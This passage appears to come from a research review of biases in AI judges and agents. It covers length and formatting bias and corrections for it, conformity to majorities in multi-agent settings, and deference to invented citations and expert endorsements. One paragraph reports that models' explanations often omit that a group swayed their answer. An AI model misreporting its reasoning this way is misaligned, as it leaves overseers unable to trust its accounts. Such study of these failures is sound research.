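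*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also found that incorrect answers tended to be longer than correct ones under GRPO. This gap is weak evidence of a fault in the loss, because hard problems can produce answers that are both long and wrong. In *R²PO*, incorrect answers were already about 70 tokens longer before GRPO training. In a better comparison, *RL in Name Only?* used a simpler training method and found that training on both correct and incorrect answers produced longer output than training on correct answers alone.

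However, *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that removing this division, together with the division by the standard deviation, makes the training updates noisier. Another method, DAPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token has equal weight. But *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) shows that the balance between correct and incorrect answers then depends on their lengths. If a group has four correct answers of 100 tokens and four incorrect ones of 300, the incorrect answers have three times as much total weight.

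### Length-controlled win rates

Judges that prefer long answers also distort comparisons between assistants. AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, has GPT-4 Turbo compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that simply asking for longer or shorter answers could change the win rate substantially. The baseline model, itself a version of GPT-4 Turbo, had a win rate against its own standard answers of 50.0% by default, 64.3% when prompted to give as much detail as possible and 22.9% when prompted to be concise.

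Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. It uses logistic regression, which predicts a probability from a sum of terms:

log-odds of a win = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(d/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ

The first term is the difference in general strength between the tested model m and the baseline b. In the second term, d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The function tanh levels off at −1 and 1, so extra length has less and less effect as the difference grows. The third term allows for the difficulty γ of each instruction, which can affect the two models differently.

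Dubois and colleagues first estimate the difficulty of every instruction from all the models on the leaderboard. They then estimate the other values separately for each model, so adding a new model does not change existing scores. Finally, they set the length term to zero, calculate the probability of a win for each instruction and average the results.

For example, suppose that the strength term is −0.4, φ is 1 and the instruction term is 0. If the model's answer is longer than the baseline's by one standard deviation, the length term is tanh(1) = 0.76. The log-odds are then 0.36, which is a 59% chance of winning. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.4, or a 40% chance, so the model is favored over the baseline only because its answer is longer.

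After the correction, the baseline's score ranged only from 41.9% with the concise prompt to 51.6% with the detailed one. An older GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places on the leaderboard. Several open models trained on preferences fell by eight places. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with developers of open models exploiting the judge's preference. The leaderboard dates from March 2024, so it is weak evidence of how wordy current assistants are.

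The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. This comparison covered only 38 models, and the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

A developer could still exploit the corrected score by cutting most of a weak model's answers to a few characters and leaving the good ones intact. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness and predict many wins at equal length. Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, which won 3.7% of comparisons without the correction but 25.9% with it. Limiting the size of φ reduced the corrected win rate to 12.2%.

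### Style control

The same regression can include other features of an answer. Chatbot Arena applies this idea to human votes and calls it style control. Its ratings normally come from a regression that predicts which of two models wins a vote from the difference in their strengths. Style control adds terms for differences in length and formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text. The ratings then use only the strengths, as if the answers had the same style.

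Formatting can influence a judge more than length does. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) compared plain prose with the same content formatted in Markdown, which marks headings, lists and bold text. On 30 pairs, two human raters preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average. Four of the five judge models preferred it 73 to 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, preferred it 53% of the time.

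### When length carries information

One objection to these corrections is that a longer answer may be better because it contains more information. Singhal and colleagues accept that longer answers can be more informative, and Saito and colleagues argue that a judge should consider length, unlike attributes such as gender or race. If an answer wins because it includes a necessary step, the regression may attribute part of that win to length and remove that part.

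The higher correlation with Chatbot Arena suggests that the correction brings rankings closer to human preferences on average, but it could still overcorrect for individual models. After correction, the baseline still scored 41.9% with the concise prompt, which could mean that some of the length effect remained or that its concise answers were worse.

Saito and colleagues found that the relation between length and preference differed among their three writing requests, so they consider it hard to correct for length without knowing it for each request. AlpacaEval instead estimates one length effect per model across all 805 instructions.

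Padding and useful content are better tested separately. Soumik made 50 answers about 2.8 times longer without improving them, and cut 25 others short to make them incomplete. On the first set, an unbiased judge should call a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. The evidence that Claude prefers shorter answers is weak, because its score reflects a net difference of six pairs. On the second set, all five judges preferred the complete answer in 88 to 100% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o therefore preferred complete answers without favoring padded ones.

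### Judges that penalize padding

The preference for longer answers has since reversed. In Lukassen and colleagues' repetition of CALM, all five judges from 2026 penalize the padding that GPT-3.5 Turbo rewards. The table shows how often each judge chose the better answer when neither answer was padded and when only the better answer was padded.

| Judge | No padding | Better answer padded | Excess per 100 (95% interval) |
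|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 95% | 7 (4 to 10) |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 95% | 4 (2 to 6) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 75% | 19 (15 to 22) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 85% | 14 (11 to 17) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96% | 85% | 13 (10 to 16) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 87% | 10 (7 to 13) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 81% | 17 (14 to 21) |

The 2026 judges still chose the padded answer 75 to 87% of the time, so padding led them to reject the better answer in only a minority of cases. Every judge's prompt included an instruction to ignore length.

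Some of these rejections may be reasonable, because the answers in each pair differed mainly in clarity and padding makes the better one less clear, with phrases such as "The magazine, interestingly enough, is priced at exactly half the cost of the book." Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that such rewrites may change more than the intended property. They did not collect human verdicts on the padded pairs. Those verdicts could show whether people would also switch to the shorter answer.

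Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred longer answers in Soumik's test, while Gemini 3.8 Flash penalized padding in this one. The change may not be due simply to newer models penalizing length, because the prompt and the kind of padding also differed between the studies, and Soumik's judges could return a tie. Length had little effect on GPT-4o's judgments in either study.

Typed decision models, which return probabilities instead of text, also differ in how they respond to padding. Jev, Kev and D1 were biased against the better answer when it was padded. Clef Flash favored padded answers, and its accuracy fell from 92% to 86% when the worse answer was padded.

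Using verdicts from the 2026 judges as training rewards would probably discourage padding, whereas using verdicts from GPT-3.5 Turbo would encourage it. The losses that themselves increase response length would still need a separate correction.

There is less evidence on length bias in multimodal judges, which evaluate material that includes images or sound. *AudioJudge* (2025) tested models that compare spoken answers. When people had rated two answers as tied, every model significantly preferred the longer recording. This hardly changed the ranking of the assistants being judged, because ties made up only about 20% of the data and the preference did not favour particular assistants.

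*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested judges that evaluate answers about images, but none of its nine tests varies the length of the answer. The closest one adds a detailed description of the image to the question, which should leave the score unchanged. On a scale where 1 means no change, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.94 and the small Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 0.74. Redundant text can change an image judge's scores, but the test does not show whether such judges prefer longer answers.

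## Following the majority, studied since 2023

A prompt can report a majority opinion, such as "85% believe that System Star is better", or show the answers that other people or models have given. Researchers began to test LLM judges with reported majorities in 2023. Visible answers have since become more important, because developers now let several models, called agents, work on a task together. Each agent can read the others' answers before giving its own.

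### A majority reported in one sentence

In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested 16 language models as judges with a benchmark called CoBBLEr. The models answered 50 questions and then compared pairs of the answers, once in each order. For the bandwagon test, the researchers told the judge in the instruction that 85% of people believed one of the two systems was better, a statistic they had invented. They counted how often the judge chose that system and calculated that a judge choosing at random would score 25%.

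ChatGPT scored 86%, InstructGPT 85% and Vicuna-13B 81%. Human raters scored 47% in a smaller version of the test, so the statistic seems to have swayed people too, but less. The scores include cases in which the judge would have preferred the favoured system anyway, so they are not flip rates.

As a control, Koo and colleagues changed the statistic to 0%. ChatGPT's score fell to 0, so it had responded to the number. Vicuna's score hardly changed (79%), which suggests that it responded to the mention of a system, not the size of the majority. GPT-4 scored 0 with both statistics. A judge unaffected by the sentence would still choose the mentioned system when its answer was better, so GPT-4 may have been biased against whichever system the sentence mentioned.

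In their 2026 repetition of CALM, Lukassen and colleagues added a sentence claiming that 60, 70, 80 or 90% of people preferred the worse answer. The table shows how often this changed the verdicts of some of the judges. The last three judges listed are typed decision models.

| Judge | Verdicts changed by the claim | Verdicts changed by repetition | Excess per 100 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
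| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19% | 4% | 15 (11 to 18) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3% | 2% | 1 (0 to 2) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10% | 4% | 6 (4 to 9) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8% | 3% | 5 (4 to 7) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15% | 9% | 6 (3 to 9) |
| Jev | 22% | 2% | 20 (16 to 24) |
| Perplexity Decider | 26% | 0% | 26 (22 to 30) |
| Clef | 27% | 0% | 27 (23 to 31) |

None of the five LLM judges from 2026 counts as biased, but most of their intervals extend above 5, so a small bias remains possible. In one published reply, Claude Sonnet 5.5 dismissed the claimed majority as irrelevant to accuracy, yet such claims changed about 6 more of its 100 verdicts than chance would.

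Five of the eight typed decision models have a bandwagon bias. It is largest in Perplexity Decider and Clef, although both are built on Qwen3.8-27B, which has a smaller bias. The claim about the majority changed 26 to 27% of the two models' verdicts in total and only 15% of Qwen's, so, unlike in the position test, the gap does not come from Qwen's more frequent chance changes.

The layout of the request accounts for much of Clef's bias. The claim raised the probability Clef gave the worse answer by an average of 0.26 when it followed the two answers in one block of text, but by only 0.07 when it had its own labelled field. Perplexity Decider's probabilities rose by 0.19 and 0.16 in the same two layouts, so changing the layout would help it much less.

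Larger claimed majorities changed more verdicts. GPT-3.5 Turbo kept 86% of its verdicts when the claimed majority was 60% and 75% when it was 90%. The median LLM judge of 2026 kept 93% and 89%, respectively.

### Seeing the other answers

Experiments with visible answers are modeled on a 1951 study by the psychologist Solomon Asch. Volunteers had to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The other participants were working with Asch, and on most trials they all gave the same wrong answer before the volunteer's turn. According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), volunteers gave wrong answers 33.3% of the time when three people opposed them, and larger groups had no greater effect. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) add that a single ally who gave the correct answer reduced conformity from about 32% to 5.5%.

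Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, adapted Asch's experiment to models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, replacing the line comparisons with questions and the other participants with written dialogue. Each model first answered alone, and the researchers kept only the factual questions it got right. The model then answered again after one to nine participants had given the same wrong answer. Conformity increased with the number of participants, including on questions of opinion.

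In a control with Llama 3 8B, the participants gave randomly chosen wrong answers, so there was no majority. Adding more participants hardly reduced accuracy. The main test used the same dialogue format, so its drop in accuracy came from the participants' agreement.

Part of the effect may come from the repeated text itself. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the list of identical answers with one sentence saying that all previous participants had chosen B, conformity fell substantially, although the information was the same. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-3 also repeated labels that were frequent in its prompt, even though the labels were not anyone's opinion. A model's resistance to a reported majority is therefore weak evidence of how it will react when the individual answers are listed.

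Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, also tested how a group's record affects conformity. Their benchmark, BenchForm, has 3,299 multiple-choice questions that require reasoning or an understanding of language. Six scripted agents answer each question before the tested model does. Two of the conditions have only one round, with the agents all correct in one condition and all wrong in the other. In the "trust" condition, the agents are correct in the earlier rounds and wrong in the last. The "doubt" condition reverses this order. The model is never told which answers were correct.

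The table shows how often each model changed the answer it had given alone. The first column of figures covers questions it had answered incorrectly, and the others cover questions it had answered correctly.

| Model | Corrected by correct agents | Misled by wrong agents | Misled after "trust" | Wrong after "doubt" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 98.7% | 95.3% | 79.4% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2-72B | 56.1% | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
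| Llama 3 70B | 35.9% | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 29.0% | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |

Qwen2-7B followed the group almost regardless of whether the group was right. Qwen2-72B was more selective, accepting correct answers about twice as often as wrong ones. Llama 3 70B rarely gave up a correct answer when the group was new to it, but did so much more often when the group had been right in earlier exchanges.

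Weng and colleagues call all of these figures conformity rates, but the "doubt" rate measures the opposite. It is the rate at which a model abandons a correct answer it had given alone, even though the other agents end up giving the same answer. This rate averaged 47.2% across the largest models of five series, compared with 23.5% when agents gave wrong answers in a single round and 31.3% after "trust". Much of what BenchForm measures is therefore excessive distrust.

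Group size had more effect than the number of earlier rounds. Reducing the agreeing agents from six to three lowered Llama 3 70B's "doubt" rate from 69.9% to 32.6%, while reducing the earlier rounds from five to one lowered it only to about 62%.

The models' own explanations do not reliably show whether the group influenced their answers. In 514 cases where an answer had changed, the researchers asked the model to explain its choice. Llama 3 70B's explanations acknowledged the influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2-72B's in only 7 of 260.

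### How uncertainty affects conformity

A model's confidence in its own answer helps to predict whether it will conform. Zhu and colleagues found that a model's initial confidence was clearly higher on questions where it never conformed, whatever the size of the group, than on questions where it conformed at least once. Llama 3 8B also conformed more in the MMLU subjects where it was less accurate (a correlation of −0.78).

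Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Besides MMLU, they used GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions without answer options. The table shows the share of correct answers that the models replaced with the other agents' wrong answer.

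| Other agents | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, wrong | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| A wrong majority and one correct dissenter | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four, all wrong | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |

Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses, which a model is more likely to change. Hussain and Nielbo therefore repeated the calculation using only answers that the model had kept when one agent disagreed. Faced with four wrong agents, the model still changed 14.7% of these answers on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA, so guessing explains only part of the effect.

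Conformity on MMLU ranged from 1.8% to 83.7% across models. More accurate models conformed less (correlation −0.64), but size made no difference within the range tested. Conformity was also lower in subjects where accuracy was higher (correlation −0.92 across the 57 MMLU subjects). On SimpleQA, the models gave up numerical answers (77.5%) more often than names of people (59.8%). The researchers conclude that conformity is highest when a model cannot check the answer.

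Zhu and colleagues found that a confident tone generally made the agents more persuasive. Hussain and Nielbo instead found that stated certainty lowered conformity on MMLU from 22.8% to 18.6%, while a one-line reason raised it to 24.9%. Hussain and Nielbo used larger models, but neither study tested whether size explains the difference.

Recent commercial models also follow others when several answers are acceptable. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ten sentences with a missing word, such as one about the "______ destruction of the rainforest". Each model filled each gap 100 times. It then answered multiple-choice questions whose options included its favourite word and an alternative. It answered first alone, and then after reading that between one and ten participants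 had all picked whichever of the two words it chose less often.

If the model had sometimes written the alternative itself, one participant raised the alternative's share by an average of 22 percentage points and ten raised it by 49. Most of the increase came with the first five participants. Ten participants raised the share by 30 points if the alternative was close in meaning but the model had never written it. They had no effect if the alternative gave the sentence a very different meaning.

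With ten participants and an alternative that the model had sometimes written, the rise was smallest for Claude Opus 5.5 (33 points) and largest for Gemini 3.8 Flash (73 points). Several words fit each gap, so following the other participants did not reduce accuracy. In the CALM test, a reported majority changed only about 5 of 100 verdicts by Gemini 3.8 Flash beyond what chance would produce. The model may therefore be easy to sway when it has no firm preference, but the tests also differ in whether it sees the other answers.

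### Allies and dissenters

In Asch's experiment, one ally was enough to stop most volunteers from following the majority. The effect on models is smaller and less consistent. Hussain and Nielbo found that a correct dissenter reduced conformity on MMLU from 22.8% to 15.3%, and they attribute the drop to the dissenter's answer rather than to the broken unanimity. However, Zhu and colleagues reduced conformity by adding a participant who gave a different wrong answer, so a correct answer cannot explain their result. In BenchForm, a single dissenter made Llama 3 70B conform much less but raised one of Qwen2-72B's conformity rates from about 30% to 39.9%.

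Soffer and colleagues found that an ally's effect can depend on group labels. They tested 12 open-weight models on nine tasks, including a text version of Asch's line-comparison task, with seven agents that all gave the same wrong answer. Conformity was 13.3% without group labels, 16.7% when the majority belonged to the model's own group, and 7.6% when it belonged to another group. Adding a correct ally from the majority's group made almost no difference, but when the majority belonged to the model's own group, a correct ally from the other group raised conformity from 16.7% to 21.4%. Asch found that a correct ally lowered conformity in people.

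### Copying in debates and votes

Developers let several agents debate or vote because a group can correct its members' errors. This works best when the errors are independent. Suppose five agents answer a two-option question, and each alone is right 70% of the time. If they answer independently, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. If the other four always copy the first, the vote is always 5–0 but is right only 70% of the time.

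Now suppose each of the other four copies the first agent half the time and otherwise works alone. When the first agent is right, each of the others is right with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, and the majority is right 98.8% of the time. When the first agent is wrong, each of the others is right with probability 0.35, and the majority is right 12.6% of the time. Overall, the majority is right 0.7 × 98.8% + 0.3 × 12.6% = 73.0% of the time.

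| How often the others copy the first agent | Majority is right | A unanimous answer is right | Equivalent number of independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 83.7% | 98.6% | 5 |
| Half the time | 73.0% | 87.2% | 2.1 |
| Always | 70.0% | 70.0% | 1 |

The last column uses the formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of agents and ρ is the average correlation between two agents' errors. Copying half the time gives a ρ of 0.35 and removes more than three quarters of the gain from voting. Copying also makes unanimous votes more common and less informative, so someone who sees only the votes will be too confident in them.

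Agents can share errors without seeing one another's answers, for example because they learned from similar data. Lukassen and colleagues tested LLM judges from 2026 and found that when a cue changed one judge's verdict, it also changed a second judge's verdict in 30% of cases, compared with 10% when the first judge's verdict stayed the same. A panel of different judges therefore offers less protection against these biases than its size suggests.

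Conformity lowers a group's accuracy when agents lose more correct answers than they gain. In BenchForm, six correct agents raised Qwen2-72B's accuracy by 16.1 percentage points and six wrong ones lowered it by 17.5. Following a unanimous group would therefore improve accuracy if the group were right more than 17.5/(16.1 + 17.5) = 52% of the time. This assumes that the group is as likely to be right on questions the model gets wrong as on those it gets right. In practice, similar agents tend to fail on the same hard questions, so the group is most often right on questions the model already gets right. It would then have to be right more than 52% of the time to improve accuracy.

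BenchForm and the other experiments that show a model other agents' answers use scripted answers, so they measure how one model reacts, not how a live debate turns out. Hussain and Nielbo cite a 2024 study by Baltaji and colleagues in which models that actually interacted also gave in to one another and stopped keeping to their assigned personas. As evidence that debate can help, they cite Khan and colleagues (2024), who found that non-expert judges became more accurate after hearing expert debaters. That improvement requires judges who are willing to change their minds.

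### Separating influence from a habit of agreeing

When two agents move closer together in a live discussion, they may have persuaded each other, or they may be returning to their model's default view or agreeing with any statement put to them. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, separated these causes in discussions between two copies of the same model, using six models and 12 topics, from climate change to whether pizza is better than sushi.

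Each agent started with an assigned opinion between −2 (strong disagreement) and +2 (strong agreement). The agents exchanged arguments for five rounds, and after each round the researchers measured their opinions on the statement and on its negation. They then modelled the average change in an agent's opinion x as a sum of four pulls:

change = α(x_other − x) + β₁(b − x) + β₂(2 − x) + β₃(x_first − x)

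The first term is the influence of the other agent. The second is topic bias, a pull towards the model's default opinion b. The third is agreement bias, a pull towards +2 whatever the statement. The fourth is anchoring, which applies only to the second speaker and is a pull towards the first speaker's opening opinion. Each pull can weaken as the discussion continues. Negating the statement reverses the sign of b but leaves the agreement bias at +2, so the researchers can tell these two biases apart.

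For example, suppose the agents start at −2 and +2 and the default opinion is +1. If topic bias is the only pull and β₁ is 0.5, they move to −0.5 and +1.5, which halves the distance between them although neither has influenced the other. If influence is the only pull and α is 0.25, they move to −1 and +1, which also halves the distance. The two cases can be distinguished by the agents' midpoint, which topic bias shifts from 0 to +0.5 and influence leaves at 0.

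Brockers and colleagues found that topic bias had the strongest effect in most of the models, followed by influence. Agreement bias and anchoring were usually weaker and varied widely between models. Opinions mostly settled after one or two rounds. When the researchers trained a model on strongly opinionated messages about climate change, its discussions converged closer to those opinions, as the topic-bias explanation predicts. Consensus between copies of one model is therefore weak evidence that their arguments were good. However, the study measured opinions, so it cannot show how much debate raises or lowers accuracy.

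### When following the majority is reasonable

Following a majority can be the best choice if its members are competent and reached their answers independently. Suppose a model is 80% sure (odds of 4 to 1) of its answer to a question with two options, and four agents who are each right 60% of the time disagree. If they worked independently, each disagreement divides the model's odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which leaves 4/1.5⁴ = 0.79 to 1, or 44%, and the model should switch. If three of them copied the fourth, the four disagreements count as one, which leaves 2.67 to 1, or 73%, and the model should keep its answer.

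Like a sycophancy test with only wrong suggestions, a test with only wrong majorities cannot show whether a model makes this distinction. The factual tests by Zhu and colleagues and by Soffer and colleagues have this limitation, as does the bandwagon test in the repetition of CALM. BenchForm and the study by Hussain and Nielbo also include correct majorities. In Hussain and Nielbo's study, more accurate models kept more of their correct answers but were slower to accept a correction from others. Asking the models to reason before answering improved both abilities on the MMLU subjects where they could reliably work out the answer, probably because it gave them something to check the majority against.

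BenchForm's "trust" and "doubt" conditions vary how competent the group appears, which makes some of the changed answers easier to defend. A group that has been right in every earlier round deserves some trust, but one that has been wrong every time does worse than guessing, so its support may even count against an answer. Neither benchmark varies whether the agents worked independently, although the calculation above depends on it.

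Some conformity is hard to justify as a response to evidence. In one condition tested by Soffer and colleagues, the groups were labelled only "Group Blue" and "Group Green", with no explanation of the difference, so the labels carried no information about who was likely to be right. Models followed a wrong majority from their own colour in 16.4% of cases and one from the other colour in 4.2%. When the models reasoned step by step, the figures were 8.0% and 4.8%, so reasoning removed most of the difference between the groups.

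## Deference to citations, credentials and rank, studied since 2024

A claim can gain authority from a reference or from an endorsement by someone of high standing. Researchers first tested the effect of references on LLM judges, which usually cannot look them up and so may accept an invented reference as real support.

### Invented references

Chen and colleagues compared human and model judges in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024) and, according to Lukassen and colleagues, found that fake references sway both. Human verdicts are therefore an imperfect standard for measuring this bias in models.

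Later in 2024, Ye and colleagues included invented web addresses and quotations, as well as books, in CALM's citation test. Most citations in CALM's released data seem to belong to other questions, so Lukassen and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write new ones when they repeated the test. One item asks for the last step in a bird's early life. The answer is that the bird leaves its nest, and an invented quotation attributes this to Nelson Mandela in 1994.

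The table shows how often each judge chose the better answer when the citation was on that answer and when it was on the worse one. The last two judges are typed decision models.

| Judge | No citation | Citation on the worse answer | Citation on the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59% | 47% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 75% | 48% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59% | 94% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71% | 90% | 35% |
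| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67% | 89% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 67% | 88% | 31% |
| Jev | 72% | 85% | 42% |
| Clef Flash | 61% | 66% | 57% |

Unlike GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o already avoids the cited answer, so the change began before 2026. This avoidance is strongest in GPT-6.1 Sol, which chose the answer without a citation about 84% of the time and the better answer only about 60% of the time, averaged over the two placements.

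For the five LLM judges from 2026, a citation on the better answer had an excess of 26 to 35 per 100, compared with 10 to 19 for padding. These judges tended to react to the same items. When a citation on the better answer changed one judge's verdict, it changed a second judge's verdict in 60% of cases, compared with 23% when the first judge's verdict stayed the same. Citations that were plainly out of place, like the Mandela quotation, could explain this overlap, but so could pairs of answers that were close in quality.

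### False answers with invented studies

In October 2026, the same month as the CALM repetition, Yin and colleagues reported an apparently opposite result. In 500 pairs of answers from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, they had a language model add invented studies, institutions and scholarly jargon to the false answers and left the correct answers plain. A typical addition begins "According to a 2025 study by Dr. Smith at MIT". Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer in 78.8% of pairs, gpt-oss-120b in 71.2% and Gemma 4 26B in 51.0%, about the rate expected from guessing.

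The paper gives no accuracy for the same pairs without the additions, so these figures do not measure the effect of the invented studies. Another of its tests also uses TruthfulQA, but makes the false answers sound certain and the correct ones hesitant. Claude scored 99.0% on that test, gpt-oss 92.4% and Gemma 92.8%, so ignorance of the facts is unlikely to explain most of the errors with invented studies. This comparison is rough, because a hesitant tone may itself hint at the truthful answer when the questions are about misconceptions.

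Both results can hold because the two studies use citations differently. In CALM, the citation appears in parentheses after a complete answer, often to a question that needs no source, such as how far the assistant is from Paris. In the test by Yin and colleagues, the invented study is part of the answer and supplies a reason to believe it. A judge might object to a stray reference and still accept a false claim presented as a research finding. The two studies also used different judges, so this explanation remains untested.

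Lukassen and colleagues compare the same answers with and without a citation to measure how far it moves a verdict and in which direction. Because every citation was invented, their results can't show that avoiding the cited answer is a mistake. Yin and colleagues use answers that are clearly right or wrong, and find that judges often accept false claims with scholarly support. But only the false answers have such support, so a judge that rejected every cited answer would score 100%. A warning about authority cues raised Claude's accuracy to 90.6%, and part of that gain could come from rejecting cited answers regardless of their content.

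### Four levels of expertise

A one-line endorsement is easier to control than a citation, which combines a source with a topic, a format and sometimes a quotation. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 models on multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. Each question appeared once alone and eight times with a sentence such as "A person who is Professor thinks the answer is B." The endorser had one of four levels of expertise and was either right or wrong.

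The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for three of the models on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. Without an endorsement, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B answered 54.3% of the questions correctly, Gemma-2-9B 62.3% and Qwen3-4B-Thinking 25.7%.

| Endorser | DeepSeek, right | DeepSeek, wrong | Gemma, right | Gemma, wrong | Qwen3, right | Qwen3, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
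| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 | −8.3 | +2.4 | +30.9 | +22.0 |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 | +1.0 | −0.6 | +41.4 | +14.1 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 | +6.7 | −3.8 | +49.0 | +9.9 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 | +27.3 | −22.5 | +73.6 | −17.4 |

The effect grows with rank in both directions. A physician's endorsement of a wrong answer reduced DeepSeek's accuracy to 18.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Influence follows rank less consistently elsewhere. On the law questions, for instance, a law clerk influenced Gemma-3-12B slightly less than a third-year law student did.

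Mammen and colleagues say that a first-year student's endorsement of the correct answer had a near-zero effect on DeepSeek, but their table shows a loss of 12.7 points. Gemma-2-9B lost 8.3 points in the same condition and gained slightly when the student was wrong. These models may treat a beginner's suggestion as a reason to choose a different answer.

Endorsements from high-ranking people also made models more confident in their errors, as measured by lower entropy in the probabilities of the answer options. For DeepSeek on MedQA, a physician's wrong endorsement lowered entropy by 0.261, while a first-year student's raised it by 0.131. Users who relied on the model's confidence would therefore have had the least warning in the condition with the most errors.

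Mammen and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are about as susceptible to endorsements as other models. The evidence is weak, because they read each answer from the probabilities of the option letters and did not let any model write out its reasoning. Without an endorsement, Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored no better than chance, and a wrong suggestion from a first-year student raised its accuracy by 22 points. Deference cannot explain that gain. More likely, the plain prompt understated the model's ability. The largest models tested had 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to current commercial systems.

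### What changes inside the model

Joswin and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, examined the internals of three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. They selected MedQA questions that each model had answered correctly and added a wrong hint attributed to a physician. With the hint, Llama 3.1 8B still answered only 15% of these questions correctly, Qwen3-8B 29% and Gemma-2-9B 34%.

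The paper uses the logit lens, which estimates the answer a model would give if it stopped at a certain layer, to find where the change happens. In Gemma, the probabilities with and without the hint were similar up to layer 28, where the physician's answer overtook the correct one. Answers suggested by less expert people did not overtake it. The corresponding layer was 29 in Qwen and 17 in Llama. The paper calls this a late layer, although Llama's is only about halfway through its 32 layers.

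Joswin and colleagues then trained probes, small classifiers that predict the correct option from the model's internal state. On questions where Gemma followed the hint, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% after layer 28. They conclude that the hint erases the correct answer.

"Erasure" is too strong a word for this evidence. On these questions, the correct option was also the one the model had been about to choose, so the probes may have learned to detect the answer it was about to give. Such a probe would fail whenever the answer changed, even if the medical knowledge remained elsewhere in the model. One of the paper's examples suggests that it does. Gemma reasoned step by step about a diabetic patient and correctly concluded that the patient's bicarbonate would be low, but then chose the physician's option, in which bicarbonate is high.

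The two papers also seem to disagree about whether models have a general internal signal for authority. Mammen and colleagues compared a model's internal states for answers written in an expert's style and in a beginner's style. Subtracting the average difference made the model less likely to follow a physician's wrong endorsement. Joswin and colleagues instead measured how the physician's hint changed the model's internal state on each question. Adding the change for a given question to the model's state reproduced 63 to 82% of the changed answers, but adding the average change across all questions did no better than adding a random vector.

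The second result doesn't rule out a general signal. The hints endorsed different letters on different questions, so averaging would tend to cancel the part that pushes the model toward a particular letter. The papers also used interventions at different layers.

### Experts, friends and other models

The label "expert" might influence a model because it signals competence or because it refers to a human. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, compared the influence of experts with that of friends and other language models. They gave four models 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three sets testing reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgment. A typical prompt added that nine domain experts had all answered "no". Each group was right half the time, so its answer carried no information overall.

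The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when all nine members of a group had given it.

| Questions | Nine experts | Nine other LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgment | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Friends had about the same effect as other LLMs. These rates include questions that the models would have got wrong anyway. On reading comprehension, the models answered 10 to 12% of questions incorrectly without any group, so the other LLMs raised the error rate by only about 5 percentage points and the experts by about 25.

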